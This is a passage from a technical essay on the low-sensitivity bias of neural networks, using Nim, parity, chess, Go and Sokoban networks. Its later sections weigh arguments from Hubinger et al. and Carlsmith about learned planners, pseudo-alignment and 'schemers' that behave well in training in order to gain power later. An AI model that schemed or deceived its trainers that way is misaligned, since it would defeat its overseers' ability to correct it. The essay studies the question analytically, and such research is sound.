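Chess positions do have such a start, because counting the pieces already predicts the result fairly well. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million games, using about 15 billion estimates of the winning chances for individual moves from the Stockfish engine. The network plays the legal move it rates highest. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess and solved many hard puzzles. Later that year, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched this performance with about a thirtieth of the computation by changing how the network represents the squares' positions relative to one another.

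The low-sensitivity bias doesn't stop a network from playing a game in which one pawn can change the best move. Compared with the Nim learner, the chess network had labels from a strong engine, thousands of times as many parameters and a target with low-degree structure, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. A rating also measures results against opponents who make mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often the network is wrong in positions where the result depends on a single tempo.

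Zhou and Riis tested a large Leela Chess Zero network on such positions. In their chess version of Nim, described earlier, the policy gave a probability of 50.4% to the losing push of the a-pawn and 20.7% to the winning move of the c-pawn. The value output ranked the moves correctly, giving White a 90.3% chance after the winning move and 18.4% after the push. The program switched to the winning move after three steps of search.

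This failure is much milder than the one on seven-heap Nim. Trying each move and reading off the network's value for the result would have solved the position without further search, so some part of the network already had the necessary information.

In a second position, where a queen sacrifice forces mate in two, the policy gave 60.7% to a knight move and 16.0% to the sacrifice, and the search found the mate after 15 steps. In a third, from a game Leela played against Stockfish, the program searched for over a million steps without finding a forced mate in five. Neither position involves parity. Zhou and Riis chose all three to illustrate a weakness, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

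Measuring how often a network makes mistakes requires positions that nobody picked by hand and known correct answers, and small endgames have both. Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared Leela's moves with perfect endgame tables in 2021. Stronger networks made fewer mistakes, and so did the same network with more search, but neither eliminated them.

### Ladders

Human beginners at Go learn about ladders in their first lessons. A ladder is a diagonal chase whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, came to understand ladders surprisingly late in its training. Yuandong Tian and colleagues at Facebook rebuilt the system as ELF OpenGo, which also learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, even though it won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

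Ladders are difficult partly because many real ones start on nearly empty diagonals, where their outcome is most sensitive. A self-taught player also has to finish a chase that can take dozens of moves before it learns whether starting it was a mistake. Slow learning could therefore reflect a low-sensitivity bias or a lack of informative games, and the ELF results don't separate the two.

### A search problem with one decision

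A network can also fail on a sensitive target for reasons other than low-sensitivity bias. In the path-star task, a network gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms of equal length leading out from one centre. It also gets the node at the tip of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre outwards. The network only has to choose between arms at the first step. After that, it can find each node by looking up one connection from the previous node.

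Transformers that learn by predicting the next symbol do no better than chance on the first step, getting it right a fifth of the time when there are five arms. The 2025 paper on graph searching and supervision adulteration attributes this failure to the training signal rather than to the answer being too sensitive to the target's name. During training, the network sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each later one, so it quickly learns to look up the next connection. This shortcut gets almost every symbol right and uses up the supervision that should have taught the network to trace an arm back from its tip.

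The same paper presents several training changes that let the same type of network solve the task. It also concludes that the task is hard because it is so small. There is only one decision to make, so the network has no easier sub-decisions to learn along the way. This is similar to the lack of low-degree terms in Nim.

### Value functions that come out too smooth

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, many methods train a value network on targets computed from its own estimate for the next state. If the network smooths out a sharp feature, the next round of targets is computed from the smoothed version, and errors can build up over many rounds.

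In the environment that Dong and colleagues built, the two actions lead to states only $2^{-H}$ apart, about 0.001 for a horizon of 10 steps. A value network that can't resolve such a small difference assigns both states the same value, so the system never takes action 1, which carries a small penalty, even when it is the better choice.

In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022), Ge Yang, Anurag Ajay and Pulkit Agrawal showed that a standard network underfitted the value function in a simple environment of this general kind. Their remedy is to pass the input through sine and cosine waves with random frequencies before the rest of the network. Raising the frequencies makes fine detail faster to learn. On difficult simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat the best methods of the time with much less computation. In some cases, training stayed stable without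 the slowly updated copy of the value network that such methods usually need.

Li and Pathak, as reported above, used nearly the same technique to favour *low* frequencies and also got better results. The two findings are compatible, because fitting noise in the targets and smoothing away real detail are both errors, and which one dominates depends on the task, the amount of data and how long the network trains. The frequency range therefore has to be tuned. Neither paper measures how quickly the *optimal* values vary on realistic tasks, and without that measurement we can't say that the ordinary bias is harmful there.

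### Moves that change when they shouldn't

The networks described so far were too insensitive, but networks can also be too sensitive. Zhou and Riis cite a 2022 study by Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues, who looked for Go positions where adding one or two irrelevant stones leaves the best move unchanged but makes a strong program play something else. In 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they tested, adding two such stones could make KataGo, a leading Go program, choose a losing move when it searched with 50 simulations. Amateur players who checked a sample agreed in 90% of cases that the new move was obviously worse.

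Lan and colleagues searched for the worst additions, so their result doesn't measure average sensitivity. A 19 by 19 board has about 65,000 pairs of points, and a game has a couple of hundred positions to attack, so a program can be unaffected by nearly all irrelevant stones and still be vulnerable to some pair in most games. Random ReLU networks also combine low average sensitivity with vulnerability to worst-case changes, so a bias toward low average sensitivity doesn't protect against these attacks.

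Go programs complicate the idea that training makes a policy uniformly smoother than the optimal one. KataGo changes its move in some positions where the optimal move stays the same, and ELF OpenGo sometimes keeps the same move when one distant stone should have changed it. The first kind of error raises the count of single changes to a position that alter a program's move, and the second lowers it. A program that makes many errors of both kinds could therefore have the same count as perfect play, so a test of whether trained policies are too insensitive has to compare them with the optimal move position by position.

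## Computing a sensitive function in many small steps

Someone who has to tell whether a row of 100 counters is odd or even doesn't do it at a glance. They go along the row and remember one thing: whether the count so far is odd. On bits, starting from $t_0=0$, the rule is

$$t_i=t_{i-1}\oplus x_i,$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On the string 1011 the stored bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last of these is the parity.

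Each step has two inputs, so its sensitivity can't exceed 2, and for XOR it equals 2 on every input, however long the string is. As a function of the whole string, the final bit has sensitivity $n$, because XOR passes on every change. If $x_3$ flips, then $t_3$ flips, so $t_4$ flips, and so on to the end. With AND in place of XOR, a single 0 sets the running result to 0, whatever the earlier bits were. Each step then has an average sensitivity of 1, but the average for the whole computation on 100 bits is practically zero. Steps of low sensitivity can therefore compute anything from a nearly constant function to parity, depending on how well they pass on changes.

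The rest of Nim can be split into small steps in the same way. With heaps of up to 7 counters, a first pass over the heaps keeps a running nim-sum, which takes 3 bits. Each step reads those 3 bits and the 3 bits of the next heap. A second pass uses the final nim-sum $s$ and stops at the first heap $a$ for which $a\oplus s$ is smaller than $a$, where $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. Reducing that heap to $a\oplus s$ wins. No step reads more than six bits of heap and nim-sum, although an optimal policy on five heaps changes its move for at least 11.25 of the 15 possible bit flips on average.

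### Which function the network prior applies to

The network prior assigns probabilities to the functions a network can compute in one run. If the network computes the parity of the whole $n$-bit string in one run, the relevant probability is that of a function with sensitivity $n$. If the network instead runs once per bit with the same weights, the relevant probability is that of a function of two bits.

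As a toy example, consider a very wide block with two input bits (written as $\pm1$), one hidden ReLU layer and no offsets. By De Palma and colleagues' covariance formula, the block computes XOR for about 1.7% of random weight draws. If all 16 functions of two bits were equally likely, the figure would be 6.25%, so the low-sensitivity bias is present but mild.

If this block runs 99 times along a 100-bit string, each time taking its own last output and the next bit, the chance that it computes the parity of all 100 bits is still 1.7%. If 99 such blocks are chained instead, each with its own random weights, every block must compute XOR or its opposite, and the chance falls to about $10^{-146}$. For a single wide hidden layer that takes in all 100 bits, the Fourier argument above gives an upper bound of about $10^{-15}$, and the true chance is probably far lower.

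Reusing weights does not by itself strengthen the training signal, which stays weak if the labels give only the final parity. Labels for the intermediate results help a great deal.

### Written intermediate steps

A transformer that generates text can write each $t_i$ down and read it back on its next run. Researchers call this a scratchpad or a chain of thought. Each run uses the same weights and writes one symbol. Its input is the original string plus everything written so far, but the correct next symbol depends on only two of those symbols.

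Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this for finite automata, devices that read a string one symbol at a time and keep one of a fixed number of states. If a transformer writes out the states in turn, the sensitivity of each step doesn't grow with the length of the string, and their theorem about steep minima gives no lower bound on sharpness. They checked this by training a small two-layer transformer to write out the parity of every prefix. Sharpness hardly rose with length and was still low at about 300 bits. In their one-pass experiments, it was already close to its theoretical limit of 1 at about 30 bits. The two experiments used different architectures, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the difference is very large.

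A theorem by Kövér and colleagues about random transformers remains a theoretical obstacle. At sufficiently long lengths, it excludes functions that have no input of sensitivity 0, such as the XOR of two bits and the function that returns the first bit. But transformers learn both easily in training at ordinary lengths.

There are also proofs that training succeeds. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows that gradient descent on a one-layer transformer learns parity if the training data supply the correct intermediate result at every step (teacher forcing). A second method in the same paper needs no training on parity. It starts from a transformer trained on "even pairs", the task of checking whether a string's first and last symbols are the same. This check is equivalent to XOR up to negation, so reusing the model's predicted labels step by step computes parity.

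*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. The intermediate results form a tree, in which each result combines two from the level below and so covers twice as many bits. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn against conflating this problem with the parity of the whole string. When the subset is unknown, the learner has to find it among exponentially many candidates. The parity of the whole string requires no such search, so results about subsets don't automatically explain why transformers have trouble with it.

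### How many steps parity needs

Writing out 100 intermediate parities is slow, but Amiri and colleagues prove that in one idealised kind of transformer, any chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. In this model, as in Hahn's 2020 proof, each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score.

Although each head sees only one bit at a time, its output can depend on the whole input, because the whole input determines where the head looks. For example, a single head can compute the AND of any number of bits by looking for a 0. Amiri and colleagues show that one can fix some of the input bits to values that attract the heads, so that each internal value depends on at most $c$ of the bits that are still free, where $c$ doesn't grow with the input. Fixing a bounded number of further bits then determines each written symbol. If the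 text grows more slowly than the input, this determines the whole text, including the answer, while most of the input bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer would be wrong for some inputs.

A transformer could use fewer steps by writing only every $k$-th prefix parity. Each step would then combine the stored bit with $k$ new ones and have sensitivity $k+1$. For 100 bits, $k=4$ gives 25 steps of sensitivity 5, while $k=100$ computes parity in one step. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers this way on strings of up to 500 bits, and the transformers succeeded when $k$ was at most about 3.

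The written symbols also have to carry information. Some researchers have found that meaningless dots before the answer can help a language model, presumably because they give the network more positions to compute with. But in the hard-attention model, a number of dots polynomial in the input length is not enough to compute parity. In the experiments, dots also helped much less than real intermediate results.

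The same method gives lower bounds for multiplication (where the middle digits are the sensitive ones), for finding the median of a list, and for reachability (whether a path leads from one node to another in a graph of one-way links). Reachability is the simplest form of planning. It needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of links, and searching outwards from the start, one link at a time, takes about that many. On random graphs with 5 to 35 nodes, transformers without written steps did no better than chance except on very small graphs. With written steps, they were perfectly accurate.

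These bounds cover only the worst case and hard attention. Transformers with ordinary averaging attention can compute parity without writing any intermediate steps, as the hand-built ones above do, but they need enormous numbers or lie in steep minima. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether training can find a transformer that needs far fewer steps.

### Search outside the network

Looking ahead in a game is often a computation of this kind. On the Nim board with one heap of 2 and a row of 100 places for single counters, a player who is thinking of taking the heap of 2 can play out the rest of the game in their head. Each turn removes one counter, so the player can go along the row and switch whose turn it is at every place that holds a counter. The player only has to remember whose turn it is, which is the running parity of the counters. A planner can therefore compute a choice of action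 that has sensitivity 100 by repeating a rule that has sensitivity 2.

In AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the repetition is outside the network, which runs once for each new position that the search reaches. But computing the policy output is harder, because the network is trained to match in one pass the visit shares that the search produces using many passes.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures where this falls short, using 8,648 selected chess puzzles that Leela's policy solves at some intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. In 97.0% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move. Running the network once on the position after each move would therefore usually have been enough to prefer the correct move to the policy's, as on the chess version of Nim above. The full search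 would put almost all of its visits on the solution.

### Look-ahead within Leela's 15 layers

A single pass through a network can still include some look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, without any search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. To see which information mattered, they ran the network on a puzzle but replaced its internal values for one square, in one layer, with the values from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land cut the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that weren't involved in this way, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

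A single attention head near the end of the network often carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting one of its 4,096 attention weights to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe that reads the future move with 92% accuracy was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe isn't computing the move on its own.

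These results all concern the third half-move (own move, reply, own move) in unusual positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* examines how far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares lines of play. Probes could still read the fifth half-move. Their accuracy on the seventh was low, though above that of a random network. The same attention head appeared to serve the third, fifth and seventh half-moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism across distances. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves. Disturbing the network's information about the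 third half-move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs the lines against each other. The paper acknowledges that its methods can't distinguish planning from elaborate pattern matching.

Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In the forgotten puzzles, the future moves of the correct line were as easy to detect as in the solved puzzles and still influenced the output, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, almost half of which end in checkmate.

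### Recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied a network that plays Sokoban. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it keeps its memory from one move to the next. It learned only from rewards, without a built-in model of the game.

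Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple probes to read, for every square, whether the network will push a box off it and in which direction. The readings form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and saw the network drop routes that turned out to be blocked. Making the player wait for five moves gave the network 15 extra runs of its layers, and the routes then predicted the network's later moves better.

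In puzzles with a short and a long route to the same goal, they then edited the last layer's memory to favour the long route. The player took the long route 98.8% of the time when the edit concerned its own path and 80.6% when it concerned a box. With random edits of the same size, the rates were 28% and 4%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used standard difficult levels instead of hand-made ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the network's memory changed a box's direction about half the time. Six steps of waiting at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network also gained computing time without forced waiting, by often walking the player in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. About 75% of these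 early circles disappeared when the network was forced to wait six steps at the start.

The two groups disagree about how much of this is search. Bush and colleagues describe the process as resembling a search that works on several routes in parallel and evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this. In both accounts, the plan improves with each run.

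Fifty steps in Sokoban and seven half-moves in chess aren't directly comparable, since no opponent interferes in Sokoban and many of the steps are walking. But the Sokoban network can also build its plan over many runs, while Leela's policy has only one. Extra runs have limits, too. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so it could play on larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however long it waited.

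### What one pass can hold

If every step needs the previous step's result, a network with 15 layers can fit at most about 15 steps into one pass. Leela also needs some of its layers for other work, such as recognising threats and choosing a move.

However, many chains of steps can be shortened. Parity on 100 bits takes only seven rounds if a network combines the bits in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on. If it adds up the bits first, one hidden layer with 100 units is enough. So a limit on layers rules out computations whose steps can't run in parallel, but it doesn't rule out sensitive functions in general.

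Many planning problems are probably easy to solve in many small steps but hard to solve in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues summarise earlier results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve. In these circuits, each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Under a widely believed but unproven conjecture, they can't solve reachability in general graphs, the problem of finding whether a path connects two nodes. A program of a few lines can solve it by marking the start, marking everything one link away, and repeating. The program stays the same as the graph grows, but a single pass needs more layers or an enormous number of units. In the extreme case, the network becomes a table with an entry for every input.

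Sokoban is harder still. It is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with input size. If the usual conjectures hold, even a model that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length can't solve Sokoban at every size. A brute-force solver is a short program, but it runs for a very long time.

These results concern problems whose size can grow without limit. Chess always has 64 squares, so the results don't show how well a network of a given size can play it in one pass. Leela's policy plays in one pass at a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

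## Whether the prior favours a simple goal plus planning

The Sokoban network learned to plan, and some researchers expect training to produce planners often, because planning toward a simple goal takes only a short program and training seems to favour simple solutions. Written out, the argument is:

1. A planner with a simple goal is a short program, even if the policy it produces is complicated.
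2. Neural networks favour simple functions among those that fit the training data.
3. So training tends to produce planners with simple goals.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues for the first step. It uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a learned system that searches for good outputs, as a trained planner does. Such a system compresses its policy, because its weights only have to encode how to search, not the result of every search. For example, a list of every turn through a long maze takes a lot of text, while a program that solves any maze is fairly short. Training that selected for short descriptions might therefore find a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

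They are more cautious about the second step. A table with a separate entry for every input never plans, while a procedure that looked for the shortest source code would plausibly find planners. They say it is less clear whether realistic training methods would.

In *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Skalse defends a version of the second step. He argues that simple functions take up exponentially larger regions of weight space and that gradient descent adds only a small bias. He also worked with Mingard and colleagues on the comparison between a million training runs and draws from the prior.

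The objection to the argument is that a planner's policy can be extremely sensitive to its input, and neural networks are biased against sensitive functions. For example, the expert's policy in Nim has a short program, but wide random networks almost never compute it.

### Short programs and few weights

The first two steps support the third only if "simple" means the same thing in both. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. Re-writing simplicity depends on the length of the code needed to write a network's algorithm in a language such as Python, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Parameter simplicity depends on how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because weights are what gradient descent has to work with. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to raise the reward in other ways, which Carlsmith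 finds the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity. The lower bound by Buzaglo and colleagues also fits parameter simplicity, because it depends on how many weights must have particular values.

A function can be very simple as a program without being simple for a neural network. Skalse gives the example of copying a string of bits from input to output. The program is trivial, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones. A bias towards low sensitivity may explain this. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so an output unit that always gives 1 fits every training example and has sensitivity 0, while a unit that copies the last bit has sensitivity 1. A preference for short programs would favour copying the last bit, because "copy everything" is shorter than "copy everything except the last bit, and put a 1 there".

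Another participant in the same discussion suggested that a feed-forward network might be "blind" to short programs that repeat one procedure many times. This matters because planning usually consists of repetition. For example, in a maze of 15 by 15 squares with a route of 100 moves, a simple search marks the exit, then repeatedly marks every open square next to a marked one until the marks reach the start. One unit can do one step of this for one square with 7 numbers: five weights for the marks on the square and its four neighbours, one weight for whether the square is open, and a threshold. A network that reuses these numbers for every square and every step needs only 7. A feed-forward network that shares no numbers needs a separate set for each of 225 squares and 100 steps, or 157,500 in total, and it must also set many other connections to 0.

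Memorising the route costs roughly 100 numbers, one per move. For the network that shares nothing, memorising is therefore cheaper until training includes about 1,600 different mazes. For the network that reuses its weights, search is cheaper from the first maze. (Even by program length, one small maze isn't enough. Writing down 100 moves takes 200 bits, and a search program of 250 characters takes 2,000.)

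### Three policies on one Nim board

On the board with one heap of 2 and $N$ single counters, three policies show what we can and can't decide from sensitivity: a planner that tries to take the last counter, a planner that tries to avoid taking it, and a fixed rule that always takes 2 from the heap.

The second planner plays reversed Nim, in which whoever takes the last counter loses. Any move in the heap of 2 leaves only heaps of 1, and whoever then faces an odd number of them takes the last counter, so this planner must leave its opponent an odd number. It takes 1 when the number of singles already on the board is even and 2 when it is odd, the opposite of what the first planner does.

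| Policy | Even number of singles | Odd number of singles | Sensitivity | Boards on which it gets the last counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that wants the last counter | take 2 | take 1 | $N$ | all |
| Planner that avoids the last counter | take 1 | take 2 | $N$ | none |
| Always take 2 | take 2 | take 2 | 0 | half |

A preference for low sensitivity counts against both planners and in favour of the fixed rule. It doesn't favour either planner over the other, because reversing every output of a function leaves its sensitivity unchanged at every input. Reversing the outputs also preserves the sensitivity profile, the entropy and the share of Fourier weight at each degree.

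The network prior gives the two planners' policies equal probability, provided that positive and negative weights are equally likely in the output layer. If some weights compute the first policy, reversing the signs of the output layer's weights and offset gives the second. The programs for the two policies are also almost equally long. Each can try every move, play the game out and check who took the last counter, and they differ only in whether one comparison is "equal" or "not equal". So no measure of simplicity discussed so far gives a reason to expect one of these goals over the other.

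Whether the low-sensitivity bias disfavours a planner also depends on how sensitive optimal play is for its goal. Suppose the goal is to end the game in as few turns as possible. Taking 2 from the heap always achieves this, so the planner's policy is the fixed rule, which has sensitivity 0, and the bias doesn't disfavour it.

The first policy also doesn't require a planner. A network can compute whether the number of singles is odd and look up the move, without considering any consequences. Nim has a formula that replaces look-ahead, so training a network to play it perfectly wouldn't show that training favours planning. Chess has no known formula like this, and the short program for perfect play is a search.

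Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult for a related reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a planner $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $p(R)$. For every planner they define a reversed one by

$$(-p)(R)=p(-R).$$

Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$, so the reversed planner with the opposite reward behaves identically. They argue that this second pair is about as simple as the first. In Nim, a system that always takes the last counter could be trying to take it and playing perfectly, or trying to avoid it and playing as badly as possible. They also find that some of the simplest pairs are degenerate, such as a planner that ignores its reward and outputs a fixed policy. The simplicity argument is semi-formal and depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, but it makes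 it unlikely that choosing the simplest explanation of a policy would identify a unique goal.

### Conditioning on the training data

One reply to the objection is that training doesn't draw functions from the whole prior. In the idealised picture, it draws only from functions that fit the data $D$:

$$P(f\mid D)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }D}P(g)}\quad\text{if } f \text{ fits } D,$$

and 0 otherwise. If only near-optimal play fits, then the insensitive policies are gone, and it no longer matters how probable they were beforehand.

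In Nim, training data quickly rules out wrong policies. One correctly labelled board rules out the planner that tries to avoid taking the last counter. The rule "always take 2" fits each random board with probability one half, so the chance that it fits 20 boards is about one in a million.

A surviving function can still be insensitive, even at the training inputs. Sensitivity depends on an input's neighbours, and the data may not include any. Among a million random boards with 100 places for singles, the two closest typically differ in about 16 places. A function can therefore give the right answer on every training board and the same answer on all 100 of that board's neighbours, so its sensitivity is 0 at every training input. Records of games do include neighbours, because taking a single counter leads to a neighbouring board, where the best move is the opposite. But a game includes at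 most two of the 100 neighbours of each board it passes through.

The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues suggests that this loophole wouldn't matter much in the idealised picture. Given the prior probability of at least $2^{-88{,}808}$ calculated earlier for parity on 100 bits, about 1.23 million random boards would be enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. Insensitive functions that fit that many boards still exist, but all the inaccurate functions together have much less probability than parity. Very roughly, each example halves the total probability of functions unrelated to parity, so on the order of 100,000 examples are enough to offset even a prior as small as $2^{-88{,}808}$.

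So conditioning on data is a strong reply if training resembles sampling from the prior. It probably doesn't on parity, because feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent already fail at 30 bits, and Mingard and colleagues found the resemblance on tasks that suit the prior.

A direct test would use the Nim board with about 10 singles, which has 1,024 positions. One could train many small networks on varying fractions of the positions and compare their outputs on the remaining positions with those of networks sampled from the same prior, conditioned on the same data. If the sampled networks compute parity after conditioning on fewer examples than gradient descent needs, the obstacle is the search through weight space and not the prior. A different result would mean that the prior's low sensitivity keeps the expert's policy out of reach at that size.

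Hubinger and colleagues give another reason why the data may matter more than the prior. They suppose that an environment has $N$ instances (here $N$ counts instances, not counters), and that each needs a completely different policy. Training has a total optimisation power of $P$ bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a system that can do $x$ bits of its own optimisation when it runs costs $f(x)$. What remains has to be spread across all the instances, while the system's own $x$ bits are available in each, so training should choose

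$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

For example, if $f(x)=x^2$, the best choice is $x=N/2$ as long as $P$ is large enough to allow it, so the best amount of run-time optimisation is proportional to the number of instances. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It also assumes that the amount of optimisation needed to find such a system in training hardly depends on the environment, and the Nim experiments give some reason to doubt that.

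### Smoother policies that earn nearly as much

A policy may earn most of the training reward without matching optimal play on every input. If a smooth policy does nearly as well as the optimal one, a bias toward low sensitivity could lead training to the smooth policy, and the data would only weakly favour the optimal one.

How much a smooth policy must lose can be bounded by counting neighbouring pairs. Call a pair forced if the two inputs have no best action in common. Suppose each of the $2^n$ inputs has $F$ forced neighbours on average, and a policy has average sensitivity $s$. Then at least $(F-s)2^n/2$ forced pairs get the same action at both ends, and at least one end of each such pair gets a wrong action. Each input belongs to at most $n$ pairs, so the share of inputs on which the policy errs is at least

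$$\frac{F-s}{2n}.$$

On the Nim board with 100 singles, every neighbour is forced, so $F=n=100$. A policy with an average sensitivity of 6, which is typical of a random ReLU network, chooses the winning move on at most 53% of boards, compared with 50% for the fixed rule. In Nim with five heaps of up to 7 counters, $F$ is 11.25, and a policy with an average sensitivity of 3 errs on at least 27.5% of boards.

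A moderately smooth policy therefore gains almost nothing in Nim if all boards are equally likely. If games always start from the full board, though, the champion's rule is enough, and it has almost no sensitivity.

Small errors probably matter much less in chess. Transformers that play in a single pass reach grandmaster-level ratings, and a slightly inferior move often leaves the result unchanged. But it's hard to tell how smooth a strong player's policy can be without a value for $F$ on positions that occur in play. The count over endgame tables proposed earlier would give that value for small endings. One could then measure a strong one-pass network's sensitivity on the same positions and how often its moves worsen the result. If the network is much smoother than perfect play and rarely worsens the result, the objection to planners is stronger, because training could produce strong play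 without their sensitive policies.

Hubinger and colleagues similarly concede that simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training need not produce a planner for that game.

### Goals that agree on every training input

Even if training produces a planner, the data may not determine its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and lead to different behaviour only when the system meets a blue door and red objects that aren't doors. They call a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the intended one on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. Since both goals fit the training data equally well, which one the system learns depends on the bias of the training process.

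Adding a lamp to the Nim board makes this case easy to calculate. The lamp is one more input bit, and it is off in every training game. Suppose training has produced perfect play for the last counter with the lamp off. Three policies that fit this equally well are

- to keep playing for the last counter when the lamp is on, with average sensitivity $N$,
- to avoid the last counter when the lamp is on, which is parity on $N+1$ bits and has sensitivity $N+1$,
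- to take 2 every time the lamp is on, with average sensitivity $(N+1)/2$.

The shortest program ignores the lamp, but the policy with the lowest sensitivity stops planning when the lamp comes on. A strong low-sensitivity bias would therefore make a trained system more likely to become less competent in unfamiliar situations than to competently pursue a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote to the door example, noting that the system might also fail to generalise at all.

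Actual training may follow neither preference. If the lamp's input is 0 in every game, the gradient for the weights leading out of it is always 0. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, those weights keep their random starting values, so the network's behaviour with the lamp on depends partly on chance.

Carlsmith considers how much simplicity could favour a schemer's goal over other goals in a large model. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Very many goals could motivate scheming, so training could pick an unusually simple one. But any capable system already needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, so a goal adds only the complexity of pointing to a concept the system already has.

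Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ such concepts, so a 50-bit label is enough to tell them apart. If each bit takes one weight, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 weights, one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Scheming may also need extra reasoning, for example about when to stop cooperating, which could use up weights.

A saving of 50 weights is negligible if training favours simplicity because simpler goals free weights for other work. But if the prior halves a function's probability for every additional bit, a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely as any one goal with a 50-bit label. About 50 informative examples could offset that, but there are none here, because the goals agree on all the training data. However, there may be $2^{50}$ goals with labels of that length, and together they would be about as likely as the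 simplest one. Neither calculation is evidence about how a real model stores its goals, and Carlsmith warns against relying on the picture of a pointer into a list of concepts.

Carlsmith notes that if training favoured simple goals very strongly, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training would produce systems that aim to maximise hydrogen, even if the training tasks all involved collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path training takes through weight space.

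This reply is a strong objection to any claim that simplicity identifies the goal. The lamp experiment would take little compute on a small board, with many random seeds, for networks that do learn the game with the lamp off. Having these networks play complete games with the unfamiliar input would show whether they still play for the last counter, play for some other outcome, or just play badly.

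### A prior over the repeated step

The objection from sensitivity assumes that the network computes the planner's whole policy in one pass. If the network instead repeats a small step with the same weights, the prior applies to that step, as it does to the two-bit block that computes parity by running along the string. This removes most of the penalty on the planner, but training on final results alone may still fail to find the step.

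The repeated step doesn't help choose between the two goals, because it only tracks whose turn it is, which is the same for both. The planner uses the goal afterwards, when it compares the result with the target outcome.

This reply is strongest for recurrent networks and for transformers that write out intermediate steps, and weak for a feed-forward network that has to store every repetition separately. In AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, programmers wrote the search, including the instruction to prefer moves with good results. The success of these systems shows that planning is useful, but it isn't evidence that training favours planners.

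A fair test would train two networks with the same number of weights on the same mazes with short routes. One network could run its layers repeatedly and the other couldn't, and the number of different mazes would vary from one to many thousands. If the prior over the repeated step is what matters, the first network should learn a search from far fewer mazes and solve longer routes when allowed more runs. By the count above, the second should keep memorising for much longer. A search and a large collection of remembered routes can both score well on mazes like those in training, so probing for marks spreading from the exit would help to tell them apart.
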